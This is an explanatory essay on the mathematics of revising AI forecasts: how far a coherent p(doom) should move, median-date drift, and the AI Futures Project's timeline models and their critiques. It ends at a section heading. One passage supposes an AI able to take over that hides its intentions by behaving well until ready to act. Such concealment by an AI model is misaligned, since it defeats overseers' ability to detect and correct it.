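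Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and a credence of 10% has an expected lifetime movement of 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. A change of one percentage point adds 0.01², or 0.0001, so the forecaster should expect to make 900 changes if every change is that size. A ten-point change adds 0.01, as much as 100 one-point changes, so the forecaster should expect nine if every change is that size.

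These are averages, and many series are much shorter. A forecaster who starts at 10% and moves in ten-point steps has an even chance of reaching zero on the first step, but a few long series raise the average to nine steps.

The total movement a forecaster should expect by the time the question resolves does not depend on how often they publish. Publishing a new estimate every year instead of every day makes the revisions fewer and larger.

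### What a zigzag shows

Suppose a forecaster's published p(doom) goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10% again. Each change adds 0.2², or 0.04, so the total movement is 0.16. That already exceeds the 0.09 the forecaster should have expected at the start for the whole period until the question resolves, and they are no more certain than when they began.

One short series like this does not show that anybody is irrational, because a single case can differ widely from the average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative reaches k times its average at most 1/k of the time. Here 0.16 is about 1.8 times the average of 0.09, so up to 56% of coherent forecasters could move that much.

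Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the total movement of a credence that starts at 10% should exceed 1.64 at most 5% of the time. A forecaster would have to make 41 moves between 10% and 30% to reach that total. The true threshold is probably lower, because their calculation allows for evidence arriving in the most erratic ways possible. It is even harder to show from a single series that a forecaster has moved too little, because evidence can arrive in many small pieces that are each slightly reassuring.

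The test becomes much more powerful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Those who revised their forecasts too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much.

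Probabilities move too much when people make either of two common errors, overreacting to new evidence or forgetting part of what they knew before it arrived. A calibration check can fail to reveal the second error at all. If someone forecasts only from the latest piece of evidence, the events they call 75% likely may still happen 75% of the time. But their probability will keep jumping, whereas it would settle if they remembered the earlier evidence.

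Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that market prices moved too much when the evidence was weak and too little when it was strong. If AI forecasters have the same tendency, they will overreact to an ordinary week's news and underreact to a real surprise.

Moods can also add movement. If each published figure contains a random error with a standard deviation of five points, each revision adds an average of 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the total squared movement. Eighteen revisions would add 0.09, as much as a 10% credence should move in its lifetime. This is a realistic worry because Carlsmith's estimate moved so far with his mood. Augenblick and Rabin think small measurement errors make little difference, but they suggest that if a forecaster sincerely believed each figure, large random swings are a failure of rationality rather than a flaw in the data.

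### How likely is a tenfold rise?

A credence that starts at p should reach a higher value q with a probability of at most p/q. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely and believes there is some chance, r, that this credence will one day reach 30%. If it does, they will then think a catastrophe 30% likely, so those futures contribute r × 30% to the probability of catastrophe today. That contribution cannot be more than 10%, so r cannot be more than a third.

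Under the same ceiling, a coherent forecaster has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling their credence and at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying it by ten. So across many coherent estimates, no more than one in ten should ever show a tenfold rise like Noah Smith's.

That still allows some dramatic revisions. If 50 commentators start at 1%, up to five of them, on average, could coherently reach 10%. Those five would also be the most likely to discuss their revisions publicly, for example on podcasts. Commentators follow the same events, so their credences tend to rise together, and 50 simultaneous rises may reflect one surprising event rather than 50 separate mistakes. If the commentators are well calibrated, nine out of ten estimates that rise to 10% will be false alarms.

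The ceiling is very low for extreme estimates. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report put the risk at about one in five million. A coherent forecaster with that estimate should give at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

Few people who state such numbers have considered what those numbers imply about the future. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. This person has received no astonishing evidence about potatoes, and neither number was a considered belief. Carlsmith thinks people who make this kind of mistake should say "oops" and adopt the better estimate. Keeping the new figure low to look consistent would make the forecast worse.

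The ceiling also gives a stricter test of the zigzag between 10% and 30%. The first rise, from 10% to 30%, has a probability of at most 10/30. For the forecast to fall back to 10%, the forecaster's credence in safety has to rise from 70% to 90%, which has a probability of at most 70/90. One round trip therefore has a probability of at most 26%, two at most 7%, and four less than 0.5%. Swings near the middle of the scale are much less surprising. In an example from MIT, a price that starts at 50 and moves one point at a time has about an even chance of going to 45, 55, 45 and 55 again before it reaches 0 or 100.

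Even the 7% may make this zigzag seem more suspicious than it is. A critic who noticed it after the fact might have found many other patterns equally suspicious, and the chance that at least one such pattern would appear is higher than 7%.

### Should p(doom) change every week?

Most people who publish a p(doom) revise it rarely. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa argues that there will be many weeks in which a well-calibrated forecaster who thinks about AI enough changes their estimate by a percentage point or more. He starts with a random walk, in which a credence is equally likely to rise or fall by one point at each step until it reaches 0% or 100%. From 50%, that takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over the next ten years, the forecaster should make nearly five one-point changes a week.

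Kwa expects fewer changes than that in practice, because some of the evidence will come in large pieces. He claims that an ideal market price for AI doom would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

How often a forecast should move depends on its starting probability and its deadline. A forecaster who starts at 10% should expect 900 steps, or fewer than two a week over ten years. For a question about catastrophe by 2100, the same 900 steps come to about one a month.

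Several readers objected to the random walk. The martingale property determines the average change, but not whether evidence arrives gradually or all at once. A reader whom Kwa calls Lawrence imagined a forecaster who gives a 50% chance to an AI takeover, equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, and who will see no evidence either way until it happens or the ten years are up. In an uneventful week, this forecaster's credence falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. It moves by a full point or more only in the week the takeover begins, which happens in half of all possible futures. The expected lifetime movement is 0.25, exactly as in the random walk, but most of it comes from that week.

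Kwa answered that the conclusion does not depend on a perfect random walk. The S&P 500 moves by 10% in a week only a couple of times a decade, but it moves by 1% in a week very often. He and Lawrence eventually agreed that some mathematical models produce frequent one-point changes and others do not, and that Lawrence's model, in which no evidence arrives until the end, almost never fits a sufficiently smart forecaster. Lawrence remained unsure whether most people should change their estimates as often as Kwa suggests.

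How often a forecaster's probability of AI doom should move depends largely on how early the evidence arrives. Evidence about what AI systems can do, whether they deceive their developers and how governments respond arrives continually, which supports Kwa's view. However, if an AI capable of taking over would behave well until it was ready to act, the most important evidence might come too late for gradual updates. A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously should expect their probability to move less than Kwa describes, and should be less reassured when it stays steady.

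People can also use Kwa's calculation to check whether their probabilities move too much. One reader noticed that their p(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, a random walk in five-point steps takes an average of 100 steps to reach 0% or 100%, or ten a year over a decade. The reader concluded that they were changing their mind too often, and suspected they were mostly rethinking old arguments rather than learning new facts.

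Forecasting tournaments offer some support for frequent small revisions. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) found that people who update in small increments are better forecasters. But Kwa and Lawrence advise against aiming for a one-point change every week. They think forecasters do better by considering the whole question than by working out how much each news story should count.

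### Updates that forecasters can see coming

In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, Carlsmith observed that people, himself included, tend to become more worried about catastrophe after trying a new AI model. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But if they already expected rapid progress, their earlier estimates should have accounted for it.

Carlsmith gave the example of a forecaster who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". The forecaster would put p(doom) at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so their p(doom) today should be 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10%, or 42%.

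The forecaster might instead find it hard to picture such a system and guess that their p(doom) would be only 20% if it arrived, which makes their p(doom) today 18%. Then the system arrives, and after using it they put their p(doom) at 50%. It has almost tripled, although they have learned only that something they thought 80% likely has happened.

A sharp trader could profit from this mistake. While GPT-6 is still far off, the trader offers $30 for a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. The forecaster expects the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, and agrees. When the time comes, they think it is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting on a bet about doom.)

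Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake in his report. He had given a 65% chance that people would develop dangerously capable AI by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe, which implied that he would put the risk at less than 8% if he knew such systems were coming. When he imagined actually facing them, he expected to be more frightened than that figure suggested. This was one reason he soon raised his estimate.

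This argument assumes that the future self will be the better judge, which is not always true. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that they will overestimate the risk of a crash once they are on the plane, so they should not raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because his future self will have seen more evidence. He also thinks that if he expects to be calmer when he sees the real systems, he should be calmer now.

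Carlsmith accepts that a coherent forecaster can sometimes predict which way an update will probably go. He uses an example from Katja Grace, first author on the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is large enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see one and lower it to zero.

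Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable is in a similar position, and should expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches. But the boater's probability should rise only from 8% to 10%, because the absence of the sign alone does not justify a jump to 50%.

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, goes further in defending steady trends. Yudkowsky had written that a sane forecaster's beliefs should follow a random walk, and that most people update slowly in directions that were obvious years before. Lewis replies that a coherent forecaster often has a high chance of a small move one way and a low chance of a big move the other, so an observer will usually see a long run in one direction.

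Questions with a deadline often behave like this. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years and, if it has not happened yet, is equally likely to happen in any given year. After one uneventful year, the chance that it will happen by the original deadline falls to about 9%, and it keeps falling as the deadline approaches. A forecaster who started at zero to avoid these predictable reductions would be ignoring a real risk. One who stays at 10% year after year is in effect raising their estimate of the annual risk.

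Lewis argues that questions without this kind of countdown can produce trends too. Suppose a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. They think he is more likely to win than lose, so they should also think the next piece of news will probably be good for him. Good news might raise the estimate to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average change is zero. For the same reason, someone with a 10% p(doom) should usually expect it to fall as the evidence comes in, unless their situation is like the boater's.

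A coherent forecaster's p(doom) can also rise for years. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless a researcher first finds a way to make it safe. Say the forecaster gives a 50% chance to a solution within ten years, with each year equally likely, and expects a catastrophe otherwise. Their p(doom) starts at 50%. If no solution is found, it should be 67% after five years and 91% after nine. A solution at any point would reduce it to zero. If the forecaster "updated all the way" to 100% in the first year, they would be ignoring a 50% chance of success.

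But steady trends can also come from mistakes. A reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that people commonly update too slowly, so a trend is still some evidence of that fault. A reader of the other essay described the opposite error, updating too much. Someone hears one expert after another say they have become worried, and raises their own estimate each time. If the experts are all reacting to the same evidence, the listener is counting it repeatedly, and should undo some of the earlier updates instead of guessing where the trend is heading.

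Lewis explains why it is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill when other people's estimates move towards the forecaster's own, though forecasters sometimes claim credit for this. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and a forecaster gives each 99%. Nine happen, and each time the crowd appears to move towards the forecaster's estimate. But the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the larger penalty for the one miss outweighs the slightly better scores on the other nine.

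Lopsided expectations can explain long runs, but not large rises that a forecaster should have foreseen. Under the p/q ceiling, any rise that is more likely than not must leave the credence at less than twice its current level. A forecaster at 5% can therefore coherently think they will probably reach 8%, but not 20%.

### Why median dates drift

The martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as the arrival of superhuman AI by the end of 2033. A median date is not a probability, so it can drift in a predictable direction even if the forecaster is coherent.

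The simplest case is a constant hazard, meaning that an event that has not happened yet always has the same chance of happening in the next year. If that chance is 10%, the median wait is about 6.6 years. If the event still has not happened after a year, the median wait is still about 6.6 years, so the median date has moved one year later.

| Forecast made at the end of | Median date, if the event has not happened | Chance of the event by the end of 2033 |
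|---|---|---|
| 2026 | mid-2033 | 52% |
| 2027 | mid-2034 | 47% |
| 2028 | mid-2035 | 41% |
| 2029 | mid-2036 | 34% |

The forecaster has changed their mind only about whether the event has already happened. Critics could correctly say that the technology is "always seven years away", but that would not show an error in the forecast. The probability in the last column moves as it should. At the end of 2026, it has a 10% chance of rising to 100% within a year and a 90% chance of falling to 47%, which averages out at 52%.

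The median date does not average out in this way. There is a 10% chance that the event will happen during the next year, about half a year from now on average, and a 90% chance that it won't, in which case the median will move to 7.6 years from now. The average is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 7.6, or 6.9 years, compared with 6.6 today, so the forecaster should expect the median to move later by a few months. The *mean* date is a martingale. It is about 9.5 years away today, and its expected value after a year is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 10.5, which is also 9.5. AI forecasts that allow for "never" have no finite mean, so this property can't be used to check them.

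A forecast's median can move later by more than one year for each year that passes. The earlier invented forecast peaks in 2028 and has its median early in 2032. If 2027 and 2028 pass without the milestone, the 22% chance assigned to those years drops to zero and the other probabilities grow in proportion. If the 20% for 2033–2040 is spread evenly, the new median falls late in 2035. The median moves by more than three and a half years in two years because the years that looked most likely to bring the milestone have passed.

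The most likely year can also change several times. Aldous describes a "serious candidates principle" for elections. If every candidate starts with less than a 20% chance of winning, an average of five should reach 20% at some point, although only one can win. Aldous applied this to the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, in which one candidate after another rose and fell. The same principle applies to possible arrival years. A forecaster who starts with no single year above 20% could coherently raise up to five different years to that level, on average, before the answer is known.

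It is therefore hard to judge a forecaster from a list of published dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster could produce any sequence of expected values if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. An expected date that keeps jumping between 2030 and 2040 might be coherent if the forecaster sees a small chance of a date centuries away.

If forecasters also publish how uncertain they are, there is a limit to how much their forecasts should move on average. The expected total of the squared changes in a mean date equals the initial variance, or the standard deviation squared. If the standard deviation is ten years, the total should average 100, which is enough for 100 revisions of one year or four revisions of five years. The rule is not exact for medians. Probabilities for a fixed date are easier to check. For example, Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder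 by January 2030 should equal the average of the figures he expects to give for that date in later updates.

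## How a forecast date is computed, and why it jumps

The AI Futures Project calculates its dates from a trend. It measures what AI systems can do now, estimates how quickly that measure is doubling, and decides what value the measure must reach before an AI counts as an Automated Coder. It then allows for AI speeding up its own development, and each author adjusts the answer by judgement. Reaching the required value takes several doublings, so changing the estimated doubling time by a month or two can move the date by a year or more.

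### The time-horizon model

Until August 2026 the group relied mainly on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives programming tasks to the systems and records, or sometimes estimates, how long skilled people need for each one. AI systems complete most tasks that take a person less than a minute, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a system's results and reads off the task length at which the system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, which is its 50% or 80% horizon. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, the host, who then worked at METR, put the latest 50% horizon at about 14 hours.

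Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of three hours, and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours. The horizon must grow 2,000-fold, which takes about 11 doublings. At 5.5 months per doubling, that growth takes about 60 months.

The three-hour figure is invented, but Kokotajlo used the other two numbers until April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that he had cut his doubling time to four months and his threshold to one year. The table applies these changes one at a time.

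| Doubling time | Threshold (80% horizon) | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 11.0 | 60 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 11.0 | 44 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 9.4 | 38 months |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 16 months, and the lower threshold brings it forward by another six. With 11 doublings to go, changing the doubling time by one month moves the date by 11 months. Kokotajlo's actual median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, somewhat less than in this simple calculation.

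The real model ties the time horizon to "effective compute" instead of assuming that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms. Lifland told AXRP that AI companies cannot keep increasing their spending on chips and researchers at the present rate for long. If AI has not automated much of the work within a few years, effective compute will grow more slowly, and so will the time horizon.

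Lifland also gives a 90% chance that each doubling will take less effective compute than the one before. He expects AI eventually to beat the best humans at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. He also thinks an AI must learn many new skills to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but few to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks. He regards the choice of this accelerating curve as one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is the threshold, because people disagree widely about how capable an Automated Coder would have to be.

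The choice of curve can affect the forecast date more than anything METR measures. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that replacing his accelerating curve with a plain exponential, and changing nothing else, would delay his forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. A plain exponential with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

The model then adds a feedback loop in which AI that writes code helps a company run experiments faster, which speeds up the growth of effective compute and brings the next improvement sooner. The gain is limited because experiments need computing power as well as labour, and because good ideas get harder to find. After the Automated Coder arrives, the model also tracks the AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until the AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher.

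Nobody knows the right value for most of these inputs, so the group runs the calculation many times with values drawn from a range. The model's median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. The group also publishes the date from a single run with every input set to its median, which can differ noticeably from the model's median.

### Forecasting from coding uplift

METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best systems, and the authors doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. In December 2025 Kokotajlo had written that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, but that he lacked the data. By August the authors thought they had enough data to make this their preferred method.

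They published a simple version of it with three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that doubles is uplift minus one. If U is the uplift today, A is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives and T is the doubling time, then:

wait = T × log₂((A − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. Counting from mid-August 2026, the model gives these dates:

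| Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months (Kokotajlo) | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |

Changing the doubling time by one month now moves the date by about four months instead of 11, because fewer doublings remain. The threshold matters less. The full model puts the uplift of an Automated Coder at 32 rather than 20, but using 32 here would delay the date by less than four months.

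The larger problem is that nobody knows today's uplift. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who find AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, the average answer was 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a forecast date of September 2027, and 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about the future trend and still give dates two and a half years apart because they disagree about today's uplift.

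Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is based partly on other researchers' opinions. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the doubling was slower. In the simple model, the extra six weeks per doubling delay the Automated Coder by half a year.

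The authors also added a method based on revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI benchmarks. The authors extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods, and he took this as a reason to be more confident. It is a weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and all three rely on the same projections of computing power and staff. The authors say they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs.

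Each author then made final adjustments. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier, because events seemed to be running at about three-quarters of the speed in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his later, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. Charts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* give the results for the Automated Coder:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
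|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three authors started with the same model. They nearly agree on how soon the Automated Coder could arrive, but the dates by which they are 90% confident it will have arrived differ by as much as 40 years.

### titotal's critique

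The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, had some of the same parts but much weaker foundations. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code.

Titotal mainly criticized the accelerating curve. The model began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and in its accelerating version each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The intervals are 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6 and so on, and their total never exceeds 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. The table applies this calculation to the thresholds of Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic, and to an absurd one that titotal used to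 make the point. It leaves out any speed-up from automated research.

| Threshold (80% horizon) | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 238 months | 45 months |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates of what a superhuman coder would need differed by a factor of eighty, but on the accelerating curve this hardly changes the forecast date. The date depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. Titotal complained that the authors gave little justification for that figure and kept it fixed between runs, though they varied most of their other inputs.

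Titotal also found a graph that misrepresented the model's typical results, and an argument for acceleration that should have counted against it. Companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, and the forecasters took this as evidence that progress was speeding up. But if early models sat unreleased for months while later ones came out at once, the release dates make progress look faster than it was.

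Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded both of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they defended the model. They argued that a forecaster has to estimate important effects even where no data exist, that leaving out acceleration would also be a guess, and that theirs was still the best model of its kind. In an updated version, with medians of 2029 and 2030, the chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027 was still 25–40%.

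One reader of the exchange still objected that if the authors choose the type of curve and then choose inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland granted that his existing beliefs had probably influenced his inputs to some extent. But the model had also changed his mind, which a hand-drawn graph could not have done. Its early results had helped move his median for AGI earlier, and subsequent corrections to the model moved it later.

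Those corrections turned out to be large. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared the old model with its replacement, using Lifland's inputs and the accelerating curve in both. The superhuman coder had moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
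| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the total came from AI progressing more slowly than the old inputs had predicted. Most of the rest came from fixing errors in the old model. It had overlooked diminishing returns to research, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help researchers along the way. Titotal had criticised that part of the model too, and the authors had replied that they had not studied the criticism closely but that the effect seemed reasonable.

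A five-year change of this kind is evidence that the old model was unreliable, and it gives us little information about AI. It is weaker evidence against the forecasters, because Lifland had distrusted his model from the start. In April 2025, his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028.

### The published medians since 2018

In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland collected his own and Kokotajlo's past median dates for AGI. He now uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, but some of the older forecasts were for other milestones.

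| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January–February 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
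| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The April 2026 update brought both men's TED-AI medians about a year and a half closer. For the Automated Coder, their medians up to August 2026 were:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

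Lifland's median date for AGI moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. It moved about four years later over the rest of 2025, and then earlier again. These changes had a mix of causes.

**New data.** Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated AI's performance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In April 2026 both authors reacted to METR's results for three new models, which continued the fast growth seen since 2024, and to METR's revised measure, which showed a steeper trend.

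In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI progress on benchmarks would slow within a year or two, and wrote that he would expect AI sooner if progress kept its pace. Progress kept its pace, and he moved his date earlier. Because he had said in advance what evidence would change his mind, this is the best example in the record of a large revision that was a proper response to evidence.

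In the same December post, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates, and that he would revise his forecast within about three months and expected to move it towards somewhat shorter timelines. Yet he left his median unchanged. He should have raised his probability of early arrival at once, unless he also saw a small chance of a large move towards later dates, which he didn't mention.

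**Corrected models.** Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of repairs to the 2025 model and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of the new model's early results. Those results also led Kokotajlo to mostly accept the model's later date. He still felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he thought his intuition was probably wrong.

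**Altered thresholds.** Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one in April 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The model's METR score also contributed to his shorter doubling time, so he may have counted some of the same evidence twice. His revision would be sound if Opus 4.6 seemed more useful than its time horizon implied, but Kokotajlo and colleagues did not explain how he separated his impression of the model from its score.

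**Other people's opinions.** In 2021 Lifland thought that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates, so he discounted their views. By mid-2024 he was spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner than he did, and he believes this is partly why he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035. In April 2026 both men gave a little weight to respected researchers at AI companies who were standing by very early dates. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

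The August 2026 switch to forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown may also have moved the dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows the work down, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival by then. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. If the forecaster starts assuming no slowdown, the published figure jumps to 60% and the median moves from after 2030 to before it, even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. Some of the forecasters had already been making that assumption, so nobody can tell how much of August's shift, about seven months for Kokotajlo and about six for Lifland, came from the switch.

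The largest revisions are the least well documented. Lifland wrote that he had forgotten exactly why his median moved from 2050 to 2038, and guessed that GPT-4 was part of the reason. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, but the 2050 figure was reconstructed later.

### How newspapers reported a longer delay

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, whose headline was nearly the same as the Guardian's, reported that he had moved his forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

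The year 2027 was roughly the authors' mode, the single year they considered most likely. The new dates came from running a model with median inputs. Those inputs were Lifland's, which the model's website displayed by default, as a note there explained. The newspapers had therefore compared two different kinds of forecast and attributed Lifland's numbers to his colleague.

A consistent comparison gives a smaller delay:

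| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | About 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
| Superintelligence, old mode against new model output | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |

The authors had moved their dates later by years, as the newspapers reported, but they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. When the scenario launched in 2025, Astral Codex Ten described it as "not our precise median" and nearer the fast end of what the authors expected, at about the 80th percentile.

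The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It had not prominently published its old medians or its new modal years, so a reporter comparing the forecasts would most easily have found an old modal year and a new median. The group changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs. Three months later, the April update reversed more than half of the delay in his forecast.

### The same record as a probability for 2030

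Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2030 in November 2020, 2027 at the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. These changes look smaller when the forecasts are expressed as probabilities that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030.

He did not publish that probability each time, but the medians allow a rough estimate. A median of 2030 means a chance of around 50%. The table's estimates for the other dates are based on a constant yearly chance that AGI arrives, if it has not already.

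| Forecast made in | Median | Implied chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2030 | About 50% |
| December 2022 | 2027 | About 70% |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | About 50% |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About 65% |

The squared changes add up to about 0.10. A coherent forecaster who starts at 50% should expect a total of 0.25 by the time the question resolves, so Kokotajlo's total was less than half of that with under five years to go. A coherent forecaster has up to a 43% chance of moving from 50% to 70% and back. Even if his true figure in 2022 was 80%, the chance of going that far and returning would be up to 25%. Nothing in this series suggests that he overreacts to news, but after five years of evidence he was about as unsure as before.

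The comparison is less exact because Kokotajlo was forecasting a "point of no return" in November 2020, whereas by 2026 he was forecasting TED-AI. If he thought humanity could pass the point of no return before TED-AI existed, then in 2020 he gave TED-AI by 2030 less than a 50% chance, and that probability rose more over the next two years than the table suggests. If he expected the point of no return to come after TED-AI, the probability rose less than the table suggests.

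His earliest forecasts show how a modest change in probability can move a median by decades. In 2018 he gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave it 40%. Lifland converted these into medians of 2070 and 2050. An increase of ten percentage points moved the median 20 years earlier because a forecaster who spreads probability over a long tail of late dates assigns little to each decade in it.

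Lifland's record is more striking than Kokotajlo's by this test. In 2021 he gave a little over a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, would arrive by 2036. A year later he gave it about 20%. His medians since December 2024 all imply a more than 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If the two milestones are close enough to compare, a coherent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%. So either the evidence since 2021 was unusually surprising or his first estimate was too low, perhaps because he had discounted the people who expected AI soon.

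## How new evidence moved many forecasts in November 2026

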